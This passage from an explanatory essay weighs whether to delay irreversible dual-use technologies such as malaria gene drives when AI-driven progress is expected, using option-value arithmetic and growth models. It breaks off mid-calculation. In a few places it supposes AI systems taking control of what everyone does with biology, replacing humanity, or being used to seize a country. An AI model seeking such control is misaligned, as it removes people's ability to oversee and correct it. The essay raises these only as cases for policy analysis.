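# Whether to delay hard-to-reverse dual-use technologies when faster progress is expected

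## The choice between early development and delay

Some technologies can do great good and great harm, and are hard to take back once released. Governments, funders and researchers have to decide whether and when such a technology should arrive. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s as a problem of irreversible investment, and philosophers who work on catastrophic risk took them up in the early 2000s.

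One such technology is the gene drive, an engineered genetic change that passes to offspring more often than normal inheritance allows, so it can spread through a whole wild population. In mosquitoes, a drive could spread a trait that blocks the malaria parasite. In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, the mosquito biologist Fredros Okumu cites World Health Organization estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. In principle the same method could spread a trait that makes an insect more dangerous, or destroy a species that farmers depend on. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so a release in one country could cause problems in neighbouring countries.

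Decision-makers can release the technology now, release it gradually, or hold it back until a named condition is met, such as researchers showing that a second release can stop the first. In *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026), Maya Rosen takes the first position on mosquito-borne disease in general, arguing that the technology to end it exists and people only need the courage to use it. The study announced in the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti* is closer to gradual release, since its results will inform larger studies. If a gene drive would prevent a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 61,000 more deaths at the 2024 toll. Biologists have faced similar choices over recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) and mirror life (hypothetical organisms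 built from mirror-image molecules).

### Dual use and irreversibility

A dual-use technology relies on knowledge or equipment that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It is hard to reverse if people probably could not withdraw it after release, even if it proved harmful. Reversibility comes in degrees, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out. It depends on how far the effects would fade if people stopped sustaining them, and on how far people could deliberately undo them.

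Publishing knowledge is almost irreversible. Once thousands of people have read a method, nobody can recall it the way a regulator can recall a product. Self-replicating technology is also hard to reverse, because it spreads without further help from anyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts ozone-destroying chemicals, for which leaky regulation may be good enough, with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, for which "even a single breach could be terminal". Bostrom also argues that once many states or groups have a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading further.

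Ordinary commercial use can also make a technology hard to withdraw. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how a growing technology acquires firms and users with a stake in it. An innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and fall on everyone. The people who gain therefore have reason to organise early.

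### Three meanings of slowing down

People who want to slow a technology may have different aims. In *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, the forum writer MichaelA (2021) distinguished the three aims named in the title.

Ordering means that a protective invention comes before the dangerous one. One reader of the post gave the example of cheap benchtop DNA printers, which should arrive after decent systems for screening what people print on them. The date itself does not matter here. If the screening will come first either way, the printers are as safe in five years as in fifty. Otherwise, speeding up the screening may be better than delaying the printers.

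Gradualness means many small steps instead of a few large jumps. Small steps give people warnings. They also leave time to work on safeguards once everyone knows roughly what the technology looks like, which is why the same reader put the release of gene drives under gradualness. Delay does not guarantee a smoother path. MichaelA gives the example of AI software that stalls while computer hardware keeps improving, which may make the jump larger when the software does advance.

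A technology can be delayed simply so that it arrives later, regardless of what is developed before it. This helps if safety research, laws and norms keep developing in the meantime, or if countries are becoming more cooperative anyway. Such a delay protects against a wider range of dangers than developing a particular safeguard first, because it does not depend on that safeguard arriving in time. However, it also postpones all of the technology's benefits for the whole period, which changing the order of development need not do.

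### The option value of waiting

Delaying a technology may be worthwhile even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Two economics papers explain why. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs justifies more caution towards activities whose damage is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This holds even for risk-neutral planners, who care only about the average outcome.

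The effect is easiest to see with numbers, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, supplies a two-period example. A project costs 1 and nobody can undo it. At even odds it pays either 4 or nothing. Going ahead now therefore has an expected net value of

½ × 4 − 1 = 1.

Now suppose that the chooser will find out, before the second period, which payoff is the real one. If she waits, she pays the cost only in the good case, for a net gain of 3, and walks away in the bad case. The gain comes one period later, so she multiplies it by a discount factor β, a number below one:

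β × ½ × (4 − 1) = 1.5β.

Acting at once is worthwhile, with a value of 1, but waiting is better whenever β is above ⅔. At β = 0.9, for example, waiting is worth 1.35.

All of the advantage of waiting comes from learning. If she waited and learned nothing, she would face the same bet a period later, when it is worth only β, and would be worse off for the delay. Learning adds ½β, the discounted value of a one-half chance of avoiding a cost of 1 that would have brought no benefit. This addition is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, when acting now cannot be undone. Economists often call it quasi-option value to distinguish it from a related measure in finance.

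The same figures apply to a technology with a net benefit of 3 if it turns out well and a net harm of 1 if it turns out badly. If it takes one year to find out which, waiting is better at any yearly discount rate below 50%, but if it takes ten years, waiting is better only at yearly rates below about 4.1%.

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, says the argument for delay requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. Delay gains nothing without a chance to learn. The chapter also notes that postponing controls on global warming avoids spending that nobody can recover, but the warming that continues in the meantime is irreversible too. Malaria presents the same problem, because deaths during a delay are as permanent as damage to an ecosystem.

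The size of option value in practice is an open empirical question. The OECD chapter cites Wesseler (2000), who suggested that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive option value. It also cites Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forest is worth to people elsewhere. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires estimating the option value and weighing it against the benefits that delay gives up.

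### Discounting and two kinds of risk

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which benefits and harms count for less the later they occur. At 3% a year, a benefit of 100 that arrives ten years late counts as 100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 74.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 0.2% a year, the chance of a disaster within fifty years is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

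A one-off risk, or transition risk, is a chance of disaster that people face once, when they introduce a technology. If that chance is 5% this year, it will still be 5% in twenty years unless the delay makes the introduction safer.

A state risk is an ongoing risk that builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. If the risk is 0.2% a year, twenty more years add a 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 3.9% chance of disaster.

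Delay can reduce one of these risks while increasing the other. Suppose a new technology carries the 5% one-off risk but would end the 0.2% yearly danger for good. A twenty-year delay then improves the odds of survival only if people use the time to cut the one-off risk from 5% to below about 1.1%. If the technology is instead the source of the yearly danger, each year of delay removes a year of exposure, and the case for waiting is much easier to make.

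Bostrom used this kind of reasoning in 2002 to argue for developing superintelligence (machine intellect far beyond the human) before advanced nanotechnology. He held that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, and that having it early would shorten the vulnerable period between the first dangerous self-copying machines and adequate defences against them. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), finds this far from obvious, because superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. They disagree about facts. We can use the arithmetic to work out how much a delay must achieve, but not whether a given technology will end an ongoing danger or add one.

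### The Collingridge dilemma

In Traeger's example, the chooser learns the answer by waiting. Learning by waiting means finding out about a technology's harms as time passes, without using it more widely. With many technologies, people can find out about the harms only by deploying them, which is learning by use, so they learn little from a delay.

In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can control a technology early on, but they do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so embedded in society and the economy that controlling it is slow and expensive.

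Collingridge concluded that people should make decisions they can correct later, rather than try harder to predict. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list several of his remedies, including keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies whose performance does not suffer much from mistakes, and managing entrenchment. A system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large plants. Okumu's argument about gene drives is somewhat similar. He wants African countries to test the technology themselves before they judge it, though a trial may not stay small because gene drives spread by themselves.

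Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks well, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Cars emitted known pollutants, and regulators cut those emissions after millions of cars were already on the road. Nuclear power and civil aviation pose risks that are harder to control, but they are run by a limited number of competent operators with layers of safety equipment. The article counts late control as a success only if the delay doesn't lead to sudden collapse or irreversible change in nature. A technology that is hard to reverse may not meet that condition, so success with cars and smokestacks is weak evidence that regulators could control a self-spreading organism after its release.

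### Differential technological development

Bostrom argued in 2002 that bans probably cannot prevent a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories and the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people do have some influence over how fast each technology develops. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones so that defences come first. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

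One objection is that this too is futile, because someone will build whatever is feasible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, quotes Bostrom's reply in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if every feasible technology is eventually developed, it matters when, by whom and in what circumstances.

Nielsen makes the opposite objection, that Bostrom is too quick to dismiss bans. Locks will not stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Public opposition never stopped nuclear power altogether, but Nielsen thinks it plausibly stopped or long delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology by making them too expensive to develop. On this view, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on what the public will tolerate. Technologies also do not always spread quickly. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for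 printing computer chips, and the United States has used it to restrict sales to China since 2018. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

The comparison with locks fits best where harm grows with the number of breaches, and less well where a single breach is enough to do the harm, which was Bostrom's worry. Even then, an imperfect ban may postpone the first breach, and a few extra years could allow enough time to build defences. The two positions are closer than they look, and Nielsen does want bans as one tool within differential development.

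His deeper doubt about the idea is that informed people often cannot agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield protects the country beneath it, but it may also make that country more willing to strike first. Some people see deliberately cooling the climate as a remedy for warming, while Bostrom has warned against forms of it that one person could use alone. A policy of putting defences first requires someone to decide in advance which technologies are protective, and that person may be wrong.

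All these arguments take the general pace of progress as given. A transformation here means a period in which technology and output grow many times faster than before, whatever the cause. The central claim is that the sooner people expect a transformation, the more it is worth slowing technologies that would do harm now.

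## Informal arguments that a nearer transformation makes waiting cheaper

The case for the central claim sets the cost of waiting against the cost of a mistake. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A transformation will come before long, and it will either provide the technology's benefits in some other way or provide defences against its harms.
2. People who hold the technology back therefore go without its benefits only until the transformation.
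3. If they release it early and it does irreversible harm, they also lose the gains that would have followed the transformation.
4. The sooner the transformation comes, then, the less a delay costs, while the loss that early release puts at risk stays just as large.

Even a shorter delay can result in many deaths. The malaria gene drive is assumed to prevent 61,000 deaths a year, so delaying it by five years would result in about 305,000 deaths, and delaying it by thirty years would result in about 1.8 million.

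### Waiting for faster technology

Fast progress can reward waiting even when nothing dangerous is at stake. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked this out for researchers with a fixed budget and a long calculation to run. They took Moore's Law to mean that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months. A researcher can buy a computer now, or wait s months and buy a faster one. A job that would take N months on today's machine then finishes

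s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months from now. If the job takes less than about 26 months (18 ÷ ln 2), it finishes earliest if the researcher starts at once. Longer jobs finish sooner after a wait. A job of 41.2 months, for example, ends more than three months earlier if the researcher spends the first year idle. By the same formula, if computing power doubled every six months, the threshold would fall below nine months and many more jobs would be worth postponing.

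Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applies similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star, where later travellers in faster ships may overtake the people who left first. *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* extends the idea to problems that improving AI may soon make easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the example of drug discovery. If AI is about to speed it up dramatically, extra money for searching by hand today makes a difference only until the AI arrives.

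In all these cases the later technology does the same job as the earlier one, and nobody is in danger. The calculations support the inference that delay sacrifices less when a transformation is nearer. They are not evidence that a transformation would replace a particular dual-use technology, or that releasing that technology early would be a disaster.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a technology brings 1 unit of benefit a year, but releasing it now carries a one-off 2% chance of a disaster that does 500 units of harm. The expected loss is 0.02 × 500 = 10 units. If people wait for the transformation, the risk disappears and they still get the benefits.

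In a simple example, each year of waiting forgoes 1 unit of benefit, and waiting until the transformation avoids an expected loss of 10 units. Early release is better if the transformation is 30 years away, because waiting would forgo 30 units, while delay is better if it is 5 years away, because waiting would forgo only 5. The break-even point is ten years. Discounting at 3% a year lowers it only slightly, to just under nine years, because discounting reduces both the benefits of later years and a loss that would come after the transformation.

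If each year of early use carries its own chance of the 500-unit disaster, both the benefits lost by waiting and the risk avoided grow with the number of years. The break-even risk is therefore 1 ÷ 500, or 0.2% a year, whatever the date of the transformation. The table ignores compounding, which matters little at such small risks.

| Risk from early release | Expected loss if the transformation is 5 years off (waiting costs 5) | Expected loss if it is 30 years off (waiting costs 30) | Better choice |
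|---|---|---|---|
| 2% once | 10 | 10 | Delay if 5 years off, release if 30 |
| 0.1% a year | 2.5 | 15 | Release in both cases |
| 0.3% a year | 7.5 | 45 | Delay in both cases |

The speed of progress matters only if the total risk does not shrink along with the waiting period. This is plausibly true of a gene drive, since most of the risk comes with the first release, after which the drive spreads by itself. It is less clear for a published laboratory method, because people have another chance to misuse it each year.

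### Whether the transformation would provide the benefits

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to cause an "intelligence explosion", in which AI does so much research that a century of technological progress takes less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. By their estimates, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AIs doing research grow about 25-fold a year. Once AI contributes as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

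Slow experiments and scarce equipment would slow some of this progress. To account for them, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a century of progress in a decade requires a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, ten times the increase in their simpler model. Even their conservative projection is a ten-billion-fold increase over ten years, so they think the acceleration is likely unless people agree to slow AI down.

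A century of overall progress may not include the benefit that people are waiting for. The two expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. They also point out that the overall pace could reach a century in a decade with no progress in medicine. That helps their case for an early transformation, but it also means that anyone who has postponed a medical technology in the hope of a substitute may not get one.

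A reader who commented on *The costs of caution*, and who had thought about the question while their wife was dying, had the same doubt about medicine. The reader expected hundreds of millions of AI researchers to speed up medical research greatly, but with diminishing returns, since the number of researchers is often not what limits progress. The comment cites the COVID-19 vaccine, which took very little time to design. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a later delay. American regulators did not meet to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required them to publish notice of the meeting at least 15 days ahead.

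MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI could design better experiments, run more of them in parallel and replace some with simulations. This would shorten medical research without removing trials or public decisions. A substitute for a malaria gene drive would still need testing in real places, with residents' consent. The waiting period in the worked example therefore has to run until the benefit reaches people. If AI starts speeding up research in 5 years but the substitute takes another 10, and no defence arrives sooner, waiting forgoes 15 years of benefit and early release is better.

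### Which decisions can wait for more capable systems

Some people who expect superintelligence think that the one urgent task is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend, and that nearly every other problem can wait. They argue that aligned systems can solve the other problems, and that nothing else matters if alignment fails.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. They see limited value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology because they expect it late in the intelligence explosion. But they think other problems will arrive before any AI system can manage them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable systems that came later. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones countries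 build later. Rival countries may agree to share power while neither knows which will lead in AI, but once one has won, it will have little reason to agree.

One of their proposals directly applies the central claim. They suggest an international agreement, perhaps temporary, not to send probes to settle space beyond the Solar System. People could then use superintelligence to think about how to govern such settlement before it begins. This case satisfies every premise of the argument, because a first claim on other star systems may be permanent and we would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years to make one.

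The proposal works only if the agreement is in place before the probes are ready, and treaties can take years to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would speed up such negotiations much, since people and institutions do not think or meet faster just because technology improves. They compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A near transformation therefore reduces the losses from a delay but leaves less time to arrange one.

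### Biological danger before biological defence

The argument assumes that the transformation will bring defences, but it may bring new dangers first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe "for many years", partly through new biological weapons.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) makes this case against rushing to superintelligence for protection from engineered disease. It argues that nobody in 2026 knows enough to make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that this knowledge could exist by 2036 if AI compresses a hundred years of biology into ten. AI systems that refuse to help with weapons would not prevent this, because advancing biology as a whole also produces the dangerous knowledge. Governments would also have less time to notice each danger and respond.

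The essay allows that the risk in 2036 with AI might be no greater than the risk in 2126 without it. But the dangerous period would start sooner, and each year of it would be worse. It argues that AI could end the danger only by controlling what everyone does with biology, and then people would no longer be in charge. A short interval between AI that can do research and AI that has this control would keep the biological risk low but leave very little time to align the AI.

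Readers raised several objections to the essay. One cited Mythos, an AI model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and argued that if defenders get such a model even slightly before attackers do, they can repair every flaw it can find. Another noted that in the essay, AI speeds up biology but not the work of managing biology's risks. A third thought that developers could steer AI towards monitoring and early warning, which might provide a lot of extra time.

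The comparison with software is the weakest of these arguments. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, but protection against disease often involves physical equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend lamps that disinfect indoor air with far-ultraviolet light, stocks of protective equipment, and systems for tracking new pathogens. People have to manufacture and install these, so a lead of a few months helps much less. One of the essay's critics conceded this and said nobody knows whether defenders have the advantage in biology as they may in software.

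The essay is less convincing when it dismisses the balance between attack and defence as irrelevant because the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen will go from zero to something above zero either way. That is a reason to expect some risk, but the size of the risk still depends on how many people could survive an attack. For a technology that would make attacks easier, the years just before good defences arrive are probably the worst time to release it.

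### Withholding dangerous information

*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* warns that a single well-meaning scientist is enough to make a dangerous method permanently public. The argument for delay might seem to favour secrecy more strongly when the transformation is nearer.

Some forum writers have argued the reverse, that shorter timelines weaken the case for withholding dangerous information. Secrecy protects people only until the transformation changes the situation, and if that is a few years away, there is little time for anyone to misuse what they learn. Suppose publication would add a 0.1% yearly chance of the 500-unit disaster. Withholding the information prevents an expected loss of 15 units over thirty years but only 2.5 over five. If secrecy also causes a loss of 5 units at the outset by slowing work on a treatment, it is worthwhile over thirty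 years but not over five.

The reply is that AI may concentrate the same total risk in less time. In the example, thirty years at 0.1% a year add up to a 3% chance of disaster. If AI spreads skills and equipment so quickly that the whole 3% falls within five years, the yearly risk is 0.6% and secrecy again saves 15 units. The disagreement is about whether faster progress leaves the yearly risk unchanged or raises it in proportion.

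Two sources suggest that the yearly risk will rise. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, advise judging information by its likely future danger as well as its present danger, since a technique it depends on may soon become much cheaper. The biologist Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information they would need to start a pandemic alone. Neither source estimates how much the risk would rise, so neither shows that the total risk would stay the same over a shorter period.

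Whether to withhold a finding depends largely on who might misuse it. Lewis and colleagues argue that a few highly sophisticated attackers would probably rediscover an easy finding anyway, so scientists may as well share it with the people building defences. If there are many unsophisticated attackers instead, most of them might never make even an easy finding on their own. Lewis and colleagues also compare a weapon to a puzzle, in which any one piece is more dangerous the fewer other pieces are missing. By that reasoning, keeping the last piece secret would matter more if AI supplied all the others, but would be pointless if AI could work out that piece too.

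Secrecy can also hold up defences. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, which severely limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories finally received samples, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Wider access would have allowed others to check the danger that led the researchers to withhold the sequence.

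### What a disaster would destroy

The expected loss of 10 in the worked example assumes that the disaster would cause a loss of 500 units because people would lose the gains after the transformation. Many irreversible harms would not take away those gains. For example, if a gene drive wiped out an insect that farmers rely on, nobody could bring the insect back today, but people with another century of biological research might.

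Anyone who expects a transformation to produce cures and defences should also expect it to repair some of the damage that now looks permanent, which weakens the case for delay. Suppose the disaster causes a loss of 20 units a year but ends with the transformation. For each year before the transformation, the expected loss is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 units and the benefit is 1 unit, so early release is better no matter how near the transformation is. The argument for delay is strongest for disasters that would kill a large part of humanity, prevent the transformation, or leave worse actors in control of it.

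Lewis and colleagues make a similar distinction between two cases in biology. They expected the botulinum sequence to lead, at worst, to a new weapon of terror, and they leaned towards at least limited disclosure. In 2001 Australian researchers had published a more worrying result, an altered mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. It raised the possibility that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, to defeat the human vaccine. Some experts thought the paper was useful because it led scientists to work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues answer that when the worst case threatens civilisation, the reasons for publishing may have to be stronger.

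For AI, people disagree even about whether extinction would destroy the later gains. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* disputes an argument from longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. It argues that the replacement of humanity by AI systems would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive but would leave the wider universe intact. It therefore counts the loss as short-term and local rather than astronomical.

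Whether that is right depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be, which is a question of values that forecasting can't settle. Someone who thinks such a future would be worthless can keep the loss at 500 units, while someone who thinks it would be nearly as good as a human one might cut the loss to 50. The expected loss is then 1 unit, and no delay of more than a year is worthwhile.

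### Technologies that defend people

We have assumed so far that the technology has no effect on other dangers. If it defends against them, a near transformation may be a reason to hurry.

Suppose that engineered disease has a 1% chance each year of causing the 500-unit disaster, and that the technology would halve that chance. Each year without the technology then means losing the usual 1 unit of benefit, plus an expected 0.005 × 500 = 2.5 units from the added risk. The total loss from a five-year delay is 17.5 units, well above the expected loss of 10 from releasing the technology. If the yearly chance were only 0.1%, the loss from the same delay would be 6.25 units, and waiting would still be worthwhile.

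People who expect AI to make biological attacks easier before defences improve are predicting a rise from the lower of these figures towards the higher. As the transformation approaches, they should therefore become more willing to release protective technologies early and more cautious about technologies that help attackers. The same invention may help both attackers and defenders, as the mousepox experiment did when it revealed a weakness in vaccination and prompted work on drugs.

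Manufacturers fitted seat belts widely only after cars had been on the road for decades. A contributor to the discussion of *Why slow progress is more dangerous than fast progress* thought the right remedy would have been faster work on safety rather than slower work on cars. This is a good argument where people can tell in advance which inventions will protect them and can fix problems with the rest later, as they could with cars but probably could not with a gene drive.

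### Technologies that bring the transformation about

The date of the transformation is also fixed in the example. If the technology would itself cause the transformation, delaying it would delay the transformation too, and waiting would mean losing more than a few years of ordinary benefit.

Suppose the 500 units of later gains begin with the technology's release, so a one-year delay postpones all of them. Without discounting, the delay loses only the usual 1 unit. At a discount rate of 3% a year, it loses another 500 − 500 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 14.6 units, so removing a 2% risk doesn't justify even a one-year delay. Removing a 10% risk entirely would justify a delay of about three years. The discount rate now largely determines whether a delay is worthwhile, though it hardly mattered when the date of the gains was fixed.

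*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers how the timing of superintelligence affects existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A later arrival would give people more time to work on alignment, but would also expose them for longer to dangers that superintelligence could reduce, such as those from synthetic biology. The paper concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is low.

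*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, reports that Bostrom saw little reason to hurry because he judged the ongoing risks of life before AI to be low compared with the one-off risk of introducing it. It adds that someone who cares only about people already alive has more reason to want speed, since many of them will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. In these disputes, a short expected wait does not by itself favour delay, because those arguing for delay are trying to make the wait longer.

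### An uncertain date

Nobody knows when a transformation will come, or whether it will come at all. If the transformation in the original example will come in either 5 years or 30, someone deciding whether to commit to waiting until it arrives should compare the average wait with the ten-year break-even point. If the two dates are equally likely, the average wait is 17.5 years, so she should release the technology now. Committing to wait is worthwhile only if she is more than 80% confident of the earlier date.

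She can do better by agreeing to look again. Suppose she waits 5 years and then, if the transformation has not come, releases the technology. She pays 5 units for certain, and faces the expected loss of 10 only if the transformation is late. If p is her confidence in the earlier date, the total cost is

5 + 10 × (1 − p),

which is below 10 whenever p is above 50%. Being able to stop waiting lowers the confidence she needs from 80% to 50%. This is an option value too, but it depends on someone actually lifting the delay. A ban that has gathered its own staff and supporters may last well beyond the point at which it stops being worthwhile.

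The same reasoning applies to a transformation that might never come. Suppose it has the same chance of arriving each year. Waiting one more year loses 1 unit and gives that chance of avoiding an expected loss of 10, so waiting is worthwhile only if the yearly chance is above 10%. If the yearly chance were 20%, a decade would pass without a transformation only about one time in nine. Someone who started with that estimate would therefore have good reason to lower it after such a decade, and perhaps to release the technology.

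The gains at stake may also depend on when the transformation happens. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that a later transformation would lead to a better future by giving society more time to handle the other problems that come with it. But it also argues that authoritarian countries would probably control more of that future, which would make it worse. If the first effect were strong enough to triple the later gains to 1,500 units, the expected loss from early release would rise to 30 units, and a thirty-year delay would break even. A distant transformation would then be a weaker argument for early release than it first appeared.

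A delay can end once defences are ready, whether or not a transformation has begun, and funding can make those defences available sooner. Esvelt wants to delay the development and misuse of pandemic-causing agents while people build systems that can reliably detect threats and prevent nearly all infections. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, a response to MacAskill and Moorhouse by a writer who takes a later arrival of human-level AI seriously, says that many of their recommendations remain useful even if it does not come within three to five years. In the worked example, a programme that removed the 2% risk in seven years would justify a delay even with the transformation thirty years away, as long as the programme cost less than 3 units.

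## A growth model in which faster progress calls for slower adoption

In the worked example, the disaster was equally bad whenever it came, so faster progress mattered only because it shortened the wait. A disaster could also get worse as the technology behind it improves. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled this possibility and found that people should often adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster. They had generative AI in mind, but their model would apply to any technology that many industries could use.

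The finding supports the central claim only under narrow conditions. It depends mainly on how close the technology's growth rate is to the discount rate. In the paper's numerical example, raising the discount rate from 4% to 5% reverses the finding.

### An economy with two technologies

The model economy has many sectors, such as schools, banks and hospitals. Each sector produces its output with either an old, safe technology or a new one. The quality of each technology grows at a constant rate, which is higher for the new one, whether or not anyone uses it.

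An imaginary planner decides at every moment which sectors use the new technology. She is risk-neutral and maximizes the total of output minus damages, discounted at a fixed yearly rate.

The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one will, it has the same chance of arriving each year. Once it arrives, every sector that uses the technology suffers yearly damage proportional to the technology's quality, and some sectors are harmed more than others.

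Before a disaster, any sector can switch freely between the old technology and the new one. After a disaster, the planner would like to return every sector to the old technology, but some sectors cannot go back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up AI chatbots even if the chatbots clearly harmed learning.

As long as no disaster comes, the planner grows more confident that none will. In the paper's example, she starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is on its way. That probability falls to 8.4% after twenty years without a disaster and 3.3% after forty. She learns by waiting, and would learn just as much if no sector used the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this assumption "lab learning" and shows that learning by use can lead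 to different advice.

### When a sector should switch

The model has only a few quantities. The last column gives the values in the paper's numerical example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Qₒ, Qₙ | Quality of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| gₒ, gₙ | Yearly growth of each quality | 2% for the old; 2.6% or 3.8% for the new |
| α | How well the new technology suits a sector | 1 |
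| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of Qₙ | Spread evenly from 1 to 5 across sectors |
| ρ | Discount rate | 4% |
| μ | Belief that a disaster will happen, given that none has yet | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly chance that the disaster arrives, if there will be one | 5%, an average wait of 20 years |
| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |

A sector produces Qₒ a year with the old technology and α × Qₙ with the new one. It should use the new technology when

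α × Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α) × Qₙ ÷ (ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is the extra output the sector gains this year, and the right side is the loss it risks this year. The product μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the size of the loss if that happens. A stuck sector gives up everything it would have produced with the old technology and also suffers damages that exceed its output by (δ − α) × Qₙ a year.

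Both parts last forever, so the planner needs their total present value. An amount that grows at a rate g and is discounted at a rate ρ is worth 1 ÷ (ρ − g) times its current yearly value. For example, the old technology's output grows at 2% and is discounted at 4%, so all of its future output is worth 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = 50 times this year's.

Sectors with smaller damages should switch first. The planner can therefore sum up her whole policy in one number, a damage threshold L. Every sector whose δ is below L should use the new technology, and every other sector should wait:

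L = α + (ρ − gₙ) × [(α − e^(−q)) ÷ (μλη) − e^(−q) ÷ (ρ − gₒ)].

Here q is the logarithm of Qₙ ÷ Qₒ, so e^(−q) is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's. The first term in the bracket compares the gain from switching with the yearly chance of getting stuck. The second term subtracts the old output that a stuck sector would lose. Multiplying the bracket by ρ − gₙ gives the largest yearly damage worth risking.

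The threshold rises over time because the new technology's lead grows and the belief in a disaster falls. Every sector therefore switches eventually, unless a disaster comes first.

### Two reasons to slow down

A higher growth rate gₙ raises the threshold by widening the quality gap, but also lowers it by shrinking ρ − gₙ. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the second effect.

The damages grow along with the technology. If the technology's quality grows at 2.6% a year, a permanent harm is worth 1 ÷ 0.014 ≈ 71 times its current yearly amount. At 3.8%, the same harm in the same sector is worth 1 ÷ 0.002 = 500 times that amount, a multiple about seven times as large.

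A short delay also loses a smaller share of the technology's total benefits when growth is faster. All of its future output is worth 71 times this year's output at the lower growth rate and 500 times at the higher one, so giving up one year's output loses about 1.4% of the total in the first case and 0.2% in the second.

To see both effects together, suppose a sector has damages of three times its output, its old technology produces 1 unit a year, and forty years have passed without a disaster. The yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck is then about 0.0818%.

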